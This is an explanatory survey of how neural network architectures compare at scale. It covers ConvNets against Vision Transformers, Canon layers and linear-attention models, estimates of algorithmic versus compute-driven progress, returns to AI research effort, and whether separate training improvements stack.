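*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reported that convolutional networks had caught up with Vision Transformers. The team used NFNet, a convolutional design about as old as the Vision Transformer, and tuned the learning rate and the length of training without changing the architecture. They trained networks on a dataset of 4 billion images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours each on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The table combines their results with those that Tolstikhin and colleagues collected.

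| Network | Main operation | Training images | Core-hours | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolution | 300 million | 238,000 (TPU-v3) | 87.54 |
| Mixer-H | Neither | 300 million | 24,000 (TPU-v3) | 87.94 |
| ViT-H | Attention | 300 million | 55,000 (TPU-v3) | 88.55 |
| NFNet-F4+ | Convolution | 300 million | 45,000 (TPU-v3) | 89.2 |
| ViT-g | Attention | 3 billion | 120,000 (TPU-v4) | 90.2 |
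| SoViT-400m | Attention | 3 billion | 130,000 (TPU-v4) | 90.3 |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 4 billion | 110,000 (TPU-v4) | 90.3 |
| ViT-G | Attention | 3 billion | 280,000 (TPU-v4) | 90.45 |

A change in the final stage of training raised the largest NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The early advantage of Vision Transformers seems to have come largely from the models they were compared with. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers used the original ResNet, which was several years old. By 2021 an NFNet had outperformed ViT-H with less training time.

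The match is only approximate. The Vision Transformer scores come from other papers, and Smith and colleagues estimated how long those networks would take on TPU-v4 chips, which suit NFNets unusually well. Accuracy also rises very slowly with compute at this level. ViT-G took 2.3 times as long as ViT-g and gained a quarter of a point. At that rate, gaining a tenth of a point takes about 1.4 times the compute. Two networks with almost the same accuracy could therefore still differ considerably in efficiency.

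### Sixty-four language models

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu compared language models on a larger scale, with 64 training runs of models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights. Most runs used 1 trillion tokens of text, but four of the smallest models used 2 trillion. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000 and took roughly $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per token.

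Sixteen of the runs trained Transformers, and the other 48 trained linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. With attention, each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. A linear model updates its memory once per token, and the work per token stays constant.

Two of the three linear designs, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), differ mainly in how they update the memory. Each token $t$ produces a key $k_t$, which works like a label, and a value $v_t$ to store under it. The memory is a matrix $S_t$:

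$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$$\text{GDN:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

GLA scales down the old memory by $\alpha_t$ and adds the new key-value pair. Gated DeltaNet also scales down the old memory, but then computes what it returns for the new key and adds only the difference between the new value and that result, scaled by $\beta_t$. Mamba2, the third linear design, uses a different update rule.

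Allen-Zhu searched widely for good learning rates and trained every configuration at its best two or three rates. The three linear designs had equal memory and divided their weights between layers in the same way. Models of the same size had nearly the same number of weights and were trained on the same text, but used only approximately the same number of FLOPs.

An earlier study by Allen-Zhu compared these designs at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. Most differences between designs were smaller than the differences between runs of the same design with different random seeds. Some became clear after training on at least ten times as much text of better quality.

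The clearest gain came from Canon layers, which mix each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$, the $w$'s are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is a small convolution, much like the one that evolutionary search added to the attention step in Primer. In a Transformer, Canon layers appear at four points in every layer and increase the number of weights by at most 0.15%.

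The table shows average scores on 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, before and after adding Canon layers. All these models trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Design | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
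| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Among Transformers of the same size and amount of training, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 8-billion-weight Transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary one's final score with 28% fewer training tokens. The saving was 32% at 3 billion weights and 25% at 1.3 billion, so it showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. The Canon version also applied rotary positions to fewer of its numbers, so the saving reflects both changes.

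A saving of 28% corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, measured on MMLU instead of loss. The first implementation of Canon layers lengthened each training step by about 13%, which would cut the gain to 1.2. Newer code reduces the overhead to 2–3%.

Canon layers also nearly erased the difference between the two memory rules. Without them, Gated DeltaNet beat GLA at every size, which on its own would have suggested that the correction rule was responsible. With them, the two were within 0.3 points and had almost the same training loss, although Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion weights. Allen-Zhu infers that Gated DeltaNet's extra machinery may do little more than mix neighboring tokens, which the much simpler Canon layers do directly.

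### A failure that benchmark averages hid

At 8 billion weights, every linear model in the table scored higher than the ordinary Transformer. But they were much worse at finding a fact in their input text.

Allen-Zhu's test gives the birth years of five people in five plain sentences, then asks for one of the years. With nothing else in the text, all the models scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text scattered among the sentences, the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best of the linear models with 8 billion weights scored 68%, while both Transformers of that size scored above 97%.

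Five names and years take up a tiny part of a linear model's memory, so the models had enough capacity but had not learned to store and retrieve such facts reliably. Much longer training or different data might fix this.

A popular retrieval test did not reveal the weakness. The test is to find one odd sentence, such as one giving a "special magic number", in ordinary text, and all the models almost always found it in 500-token texts. Such a sentence stands out and is easy to keep in memory, unlike a birth year, which looks like the text around it.

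### A ladder of compute budgets

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public record of architecture experiments, including failed ones, and a standard way to run them. A new design has to show its advantage at five compute budgets, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs. At a fixed budget, a larger network trains on fewer tokens, so the team tries several sizes to find the best balance between network size and training data.

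As reference points, they measured two existing designs. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. OLMo3 repeats three layers of sliding-window attention, which looks back only 4,096 tokens, and one layer of full attention. For each design, the team trained 27 combinations of size and budget, with up to 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each. They then fitted this formula to the best results:

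$$\text{loss} = E + \left(\frac{a}{M^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}\right)^{r}$$

$M$ is the compute per token, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the floor. The other symbols are fitted constants. The lowest point of the curve at each budget estimates the best loss the design can reach.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Qwen3.5, fitted loss | OLMo3, fitted loss | Fitted gap | Gap between best runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
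| $10^{18}$ | 3.4649 | 3.5147 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.2457 | 3.2949 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| $10^{19}$ | 3.0370 | 3.0812 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| $3 \times 10^{19}$ | 2.8716 | 2.9084 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.7142 | 2.7405 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| $10^{21}$ (extrapolated) | 2.4706 | 2.4726 | 0.002 | – |

Qwen3.5 outperformed OLMo3 at every compute budget tested. Based on OLMo3's fitted curve, OLMo3 would need about 27% more compute to match Qwen3.5 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, it would need 22% more based on the fitted gap, or about 30% more based on the measured gap. The designs also differ in normalization and other details, so the lead can't be attributed to Gated DeltaNet alone.

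The near-tie at $10^{21}$ is probably an artifact of the fitting. When the team trained a few networks beyond the ladder, Qwen3.5 did up to 0.31% better than its formula predicted and OLMo3 up to 0.49% worse. Correcting for errors of that size would widen the gap from 0.002 to about 0.02. Even an accurate formula can give the wrong gap between two designs when the gap is as small as the formula's errors.

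Comparing networks before training has finished can also mislead. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which lets the weights settle and sharply reduces the loss. Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3.5 network, which has about a billion weights, 11 times, varying the learning rate and batch size. The run with the lowest loss before this final stage had the highest loss after it, and the run that had been in eighth place had the lowest. Runs with higher learning rates looked worse until the final stage because more of their improvement came then.

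That reversal was between settings of a single architecture, but a similar one could occur when comparing two architectures that need different learning rates. The 11 final losses spanned 0.024, almost as much as the fitted gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, so a poor learning rate could easily hide that gap.

### Hybrids in open models

Several developers have combined attention with layers that use less compute. Wang and colleagues describe such hybrids as a mainstream choice for language models.

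| Open model | Cheaper layers | How they combine with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | Mamba | Alternating layers |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Mamba2 | Side by side in the same layer |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Gated DeltaNet | Alternating layers |
| OLMo3 (2025) | Sliding-window attention | Three cheaper layers, then one of full attention |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | Three cheaper layers, then one of full attention |

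The birth-year test suggests that in hybrids, linear layers handle knowledge and nearby words while attention looks things up. This differs from the usual explanation, that attention improves quality and linear layers increase speed. Allen-Zhu's runs don't test the suggestion, because none of the 64 models was a hybrid.

Two hybrids with similar losses can also differ greatly on long texts. Wang and colleagues took models with about a billion weights, built on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 designs, and trained them further on long documents. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 57.0 on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks, and OLMo3 scored 36.1. The comparison favored Qwen3.5 because the team had tuned the training recipe for it and reused it for OLMo3, which also had less compute.

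Small convolutions like Canon layers are also used more widely now. Two very large open models from 2026, Inkling (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion), use them in some of the same positions as Canon layers.

### Why different designs get similar scores

The data may set the limit. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone scored 86.8%, and pre-training on 4 billion other images raised the design's score to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network, meaning one that is flexible enough and trains stably.

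Data also had a large effect on language models. Nvidia trained three models with 8 billion weights, each on 1 trillion tokens from a different text collection, and they averaged 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1 on ten benchmarks. Canon layers added about one point on the same benchmarks. The training setup had a larger effect than Canon layers, since Allen-Zhu's ordinary Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data, size and number of tokens.

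*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on other text and tasks. The relation depended mainly on the training data, and switching from a Transformer to Mamba made little difference. This finding concerns how a given loss carries over to other tasks, so an architecture could still reach that loss with much less compute.

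Canon layers improved Transformers trained on the same text, so the strong influence of data doesn't rule out better architectures. Early comparisons of ResNets and Vision Transformers also showed that how much a network learns from limited data depends on its architecture.

Another explanation is that there are many good designs. Convolution, attention and Mixer's fixed mixing all work well on images, and two different memory rules gave almost identical losses on text. If so, researchers don't have to find one particular architecture, but they may gain little by switching from one good family to another.

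However, these networks are not a random sample of possible designs, because researchers had refined each family for years and failed designs seldom appear in such comparisons. Wang and colleagues counted 2,919 papers on language-model architecture between late 2023 and late 2026, and note that developers rarely report which ideas they abandoned. The successful designs also have a lot in common. Mixer and the Vision Transformer both use skip connections, normalization and the same kind of small network at each position, and differ mainly in how they move information between positions.

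Some plausible designs perform poorly. LSTMs needed many times more compute to match Transformers, and the Performer stayed far behind at every size in the tests by Tay and colleagues. GLA performs poorly without a short convolution. The evidence better fits the view that several kinds of design work well than the view that almost any design does.

The benchmarks may also be too coarse to separate the designs, and this explanation has the most direct support. The benefit of Canon layers could not be seen after 100 billion tokens of training but was clear after 1 trillion. An ordinary Transformer with 1.3 billion weights averaged 57.7 on the 13 benchmarks after both 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, although its perplexity had improved. The longer runs used different batch sizes and learning rates.

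Coarse scores make the differences between designs look smaller than they are, and a search that proceeds by small improvements fails if it can't detect them. More compute can help, but a better test can reveal the same differences with far less. Allen-Zhu had first found the benefit of Canon layers, and the weakness of linear models at retrieval, by training networks with under 100 million weights on artificial tasks designed to isolate particular skills. Each of those runs used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than a full-size run. Their results predicted most of the differences that later appeared at full size, as well as the near-tie between GLA and Gated DeltaNet.

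## How much past progress came from scale and how much from design

If strong designs perform about equally at the same compute, growth in compute, rather than better design, may explain most of AI's progress since 2012. Several groups have tried to separate the two effects, and they estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of thousands. Most of that gain, though, seems to come from a few changes that help mainly in large training runs.

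### The argument that compute matters most

The best-known argument for crediting compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It rests on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, the built-in knowledge stops paying off and can even hold back progress.
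4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

These claims depend on the cost of computation continuing to fall exponentially. If all this holds, researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving as computation grows. In chess, for example, a computer using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. Speech recognition systems first relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, then on statistics, and then on neural networks.

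Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" draws its examples from successes and doesn't count the times when more computation failed to help. It also lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept, though convolution builds in a human assumption about images. Vision Transformers later did without convolution when trained on enough data, which fits Sutton's argument. But he objects to building in human knowledge of a subject, not to looking for better general methods, and his argument doesn't show how hard those methods are to find.

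Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied measurements that seemed to support the case for compute. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and varied the shape of the network while keeping its size the same. A Transformer with $n$ layers and width $d$ (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) has about

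$$N \approx 12\,n\,d^2$$

weights, so they made the network narrower as they added layers. The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly did worse.

A wide range of network shapes therefore work about equally well, so a good one is easy to find. But even a few percent difference in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. In the same team's scaling law, loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, so making up a 3% difference takes $1.03^{1/0.05}$, or about 1.8, times as much compute. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) also disputes the original finding that shape matters little, and fits different exponents for depth and width.

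The team got a different result when they changed the architecture rather than the shape. LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but were worse at predicting later words.

### Compute needs a design that can use it

The main objection to crediting compute for past progress is that extra compute was of little use until someone invented a way to use it. Sutton mentions this step in passing in his essay, writing that computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". A history of progress through scaling is therefore compatible with such means being rare and hard to find. Researchers might have made a few lucky finds and then spent years scaling them up.

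Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, similarly argue that model research has improved language models mainly by pushing back the limits on scale, and only secondarily by reaching the same performance with fewer FLOPs. As networks and computer clusters grow, the corrections to the weights can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish.

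If a design and a large amount of compute are each nearly useless without the other, there is no single correct way to split the credit between them. Researchers can still answer the narrower question of how much more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones, which is called the compute-equivalent gain.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from published results. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training data, publication date and perplexity on standard texts such as Penn Treebank. Then they fitted a scaling law in which both weights and data become more effective every year:

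$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}\,e^{-a't} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-b't}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the time in years since a reference date. The other symbols are fitted constants. A year of better methods lowers the loss just as a larger network and more data would. The effective size of a network with a fixed number of weights doubles every $a\ln 2/a'$ years, and the effective amount of data doubles every $b\ln 2/b'$ years. Since training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates.

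The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by testing how well each predicted models outside the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of about eight months, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives the often-quoted gain of 22,000, or 14.4 halvings. (Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023.)

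Over the same years, training compute grew about a million-fold. Compute contributed 6 powers of ten and better methods 4.3. In a different calculation, which compared pairs of models, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance. The Transformer alone contributed a factor of 7.2, although the confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7.

The 22,000-fold gain is a yearly rate extended over nine years. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no two models in the dataset differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. The method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, and it can't reliably separate either from the effect of more compute, because developers introduced new methods and larger training runs at the same time.

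Another weakness is the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the original estimate, reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal. The error bars in the studies he reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is now about tenfold a year, including gains from the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

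### Putting the old parts back

A more direct approach is to rerun the old methods. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet, the best network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

Gundlach and colleagues did something similar for language models. They ran ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, retuning the learning rate each time, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

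| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions instead of the original position codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, an older activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

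Even these gains overstate what the changes achieved together. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the move from LSTMs to an early Transformer, implies that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. This comparison is at a loss of 5.3, the easier of the two targets at which the team compared Transformers with LSTMs. For the changes made after the first Transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times, or 2.7 times when comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves.

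The researchers suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping it in would make the modern engine look more important than it is.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small networks, so the team took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together with the measured 7.9, these come to about 76. At small scale, that leaves a factor of 290 in the estimate of 22,000 unexplained.

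### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from changes that help more in larger training runs. To look for them, the team trained three families of networks with 1.6 to 29 million weights: modern Transformers, LSTMs, and "retro" Transformers with four of the older components. For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, the best loss at each level of compute $C$ followed these curves:

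$$L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster with compute because its exponent is larger. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs a multiple of $C$ that grows in proportion to $C^{0.093/0.067-1}$, or about $C^{0.39}$. Each tenfold increase in $C$ therefore raises this multiple by a factor of about 2.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted multiple is about 77.

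The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later components gave nearly the same advantage at every size. The researchers treat this advantage as constant, but the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093, taken literally, would nearly double it over six more powers of ten.

The other change whose benefit grew with compute was the correction of Kaplan's advice to spend most extra compute on larger networks instead of more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this benefit without training any models. They assumed the 2022 scaling law was correct, calculated the loss a developer would get by following the older advice, and then calculated how much compute the developer would need to reach the same loss by following the newer advice. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Ho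 and colleagues had earlier estimated a two- to fourfold reduction for the largest models of their time.

Extended to that 2023 level, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by the older advice gives a gain of 352. Rebalancing multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

$$\frac{\log_{10} 352 + \log_{10} 3.7}{\log_{10} 3{,}360} = \frac{2.55 + 0.57}{3.53} \approx 0.88$$

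The change of architecture accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain and the rebalancing for 16%, or 88% together. Of the remaining factor of 2.6, mixtures of experts account for 2, according to the borrowed estimate. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small innovations or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

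The result depends on extending the curves about five powers of ten beyond the largest networks in the experiment. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated in them is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

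The LSTM's exponent may also be too pessimistic. The team tuned the learning rate at many sizes and found that one layer worked better than two, but few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, whereas Transformers have had years of work. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. LSTMs do relatively well near the start of a passage, so longer passages would probably have shown a larger gap between the two.

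The gain from mixtures of experts may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the gain at 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and another that puts it at 20-fold at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain increases with compute. The notes also quote an earlier version of the reconstruction, which gave a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but only 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. The first figure means the required compute halved every 7 months, and the second means it halved every 13.

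The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixtures of experts seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, assuming that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain. The apparent yearly progress comes entirely from using the Transformer, an old invention, at larger scales.

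### The contribution of data

Some of what looks like better design may be better training text. Patel and Han took a training recipe for each year from 2019 (GPT-2's) to 2025 (that of the open model OLMo-2) and combined these recipes with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

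Changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the two separate gains. The recipes might look better at larger scales, where their added stability matters more. The researchers also tuned little besides the learning rate. They expect careful filtering of text to matter less for large networks, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

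*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) studied released models instead of experiments. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while methods shared by all developers gave a 7.5-fold gain. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability, and the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. That drop is much larger than the small gains in the ablations would suggest. One possible reason is that small models can now learn from the output of large ones, an effect that experiments on architecture don't measure.

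### Returns to research effort

A large gain in efficiency could come from easy discoveries or from a huge amount of research. To tell these apart, economists compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research. Their usual model is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is efficiency, $E$ is research effort, $\theta$ is a constant, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ have the same meaning as in the growth model that Ord discusses. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort. When the total research done so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of $2^r$. The condition for runaway growth in that model, $\lambda > \beta$, is the same as $r > 1$. If $r$ is below 1, progress by automated research slows down.

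If efficiency has grown at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grew at a steady rate $g_E$, then $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$ must have stayed constant, which gives

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has the best data for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers log every test of a proposed change. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ for language models in two ways. Tadepalli (2026) gives the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

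| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software | Number of authors | Medians above 1, but not significantly |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Number of papers | Central estimate above 1, very uncertain |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 |
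| AI research, Tadepalli | Combined research inputs | 1.07 (95% interval 0.45–2.52) |
| Whole US economy | Research effort | About 0.25–0.32 |

The 0.96 follows from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grew at about 1.15. Efficiency grew at 1.1, which is a threefold gain each year, and $1.1/1.15 \approx 0.96$. The calculation leaves out research outside OpenAI, such as in universities. That research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise $r$.

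Staff and compute grew together, so the data can't show which of them produced the progress. This matters for automated research, which would multiply the researchers but not the chips. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, only a third of the return is left, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that runaway growth requires researchers to substitute for compute sufficiently well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently a model runs after training.

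The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues also casts doubt on $g_A$. If much of the measured gain came from running old inventions at larger scale, research didn't produce it, and $g_A$ is too high. A halving time of 13 months, estimated with compute held constant, lowers $g_A$ to 0.64 and $r$ to about 0.56. The tenfold yearly gain that Ho now favors raises $g_A$ to 2.3 and $r$ to 2.0. So $r$ could be well below or well above 1, depending on a rate that nobody has measured properly.

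Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion by simulation. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulated cases, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains affected the result more than all the other inputs combined. Progress became self-sustaining in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest gains, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it may overstate how often progress becomes self-sustaining.

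Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback, in which better AI speeds up AI research, could overcome diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues find that this feedback isn't yet strong enough. They calculate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports from engineers who use AI, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

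### What a few large gains imply for the search

When two changes account for most of the gain, such valuable changes seem at first to be rare and hard to find. Small trials can also fail to show their advantage, so researchers might drop them too early.

The Transformer's advantage, however, was visible at small scale. At around $10^{15}$ FLOPs, the Transformer already had a 7.9-fold advantage, far more than noise could produce. Its steeper curve was also visible in networks with under 30 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Once somebody had proposed the Transformer, a search could have recognized it with little compute by comparing the slopes of such curves instead of scores at a single size. We don't know how many proposals it takes to reach a design that good, because these studies look back only at designs that succeeded.

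Rebalancing network size and training data was closer to hill-climbing. Developers adjusted one ratio, and they could find a better value by training networks of different sizes with the same amount of compute.

More compute may make the search for better designs easier. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, so a researcher would need much less skill to notice the improvement. Larger training runs may also reveal the advantages of designs that aren't worth using today. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose both benefits.

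Small changes continued to bring gains in the meantime, though slowly. By the reconstruction's figures, a developer who started with an early Transformer in 2017 and made only the later improvements would have gained a factor of 2.6 from components and 3.7 from rebalancing by 2023. Together, that is almost tenfold in six years, or a little under 50% a year, without replacing the basic architecture.

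## Whether separate improvements add up when combined

Small improvements matter much more if they still help when combined with others. Researchers usually test a new method by itself against a plain baseline, which doesn't show how much it would help a network that already uses ten others.

Suppose training a network takes 90 hours, and each of two changes gives a 1.5-fold gain, so that either one alone cuts the time to 60 hours. Using both could turn out in several ways:

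| How the changes combine | Hours with both | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 30 | 3.0 |
| Full stacking | 40 | 2.25 |
| Partial overlap | 48 | 1.9 |
| Complete overlap | 60 | 1.5 |
| Conflict | 75 | 1.2 |

When two improvements stack fully, their speedups multiply, because each shortens the training that remains after the other. Their gains overlap when they fix the same problem, as Canon layers and Gated DeltaNet's memory rule seem to do. When they conflict, using both is worse than using either alone.

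If researchers measure loss instead of time, gains that stack are additive, so two reductions of 0.05 make a reduction of 0.10. For small gains the two descriptions nearly agree, since on a scaling law each 1.5-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same amount. The interaction between changes $A$ and $B$ is the departure from simple addition:

$$I = (L_{AB} - L_A) - (L_B - L_0)$$

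Here $L_0$ is the baseline's loss, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses with one change, and $L_{AB}$ is the loss with both. The first bracket is the effect of $B$ when $A$ is already present, and the second is the effect of $B$ alone. If $I$ is zero, the gains add up. If it is positive, $B$ helps less in a network that already has $A$.

### Five changes in sixteen combinations

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, measured these interactions in a Transformer with eight layers and about 51 million weights, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The experiment covered five changes:

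- **Experts** replace the feed-forward network in seven of the layers with 32 small ones, of which each token uses three, plus one that every token uses.
- **Muon** replaces AdamW as the optimizer for most of the weights.
- **Hybrid layers** put Gated DeltaNet in place of attention in six of the layers.
- **Extra normalization** steadies the numbers at more points in the network.
- **A gate** lets the network scale down the output of each attention step.

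Five changes make 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 that contain an odd number of changes (five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five), using two random seeds for each. The effect of a change is the average loss of the eight combinations that include it minus the average loss of the other eight.

In this design, every run helps measure every change. Testing the changes one at a time against a baseline would take more than 80 runs to reach the precision Sengupta got from 32.

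| Change | Average effect on loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Experts | −0.098 |
| Muon | −0.051 |
| Hybrid layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| Gate | +0.002 |

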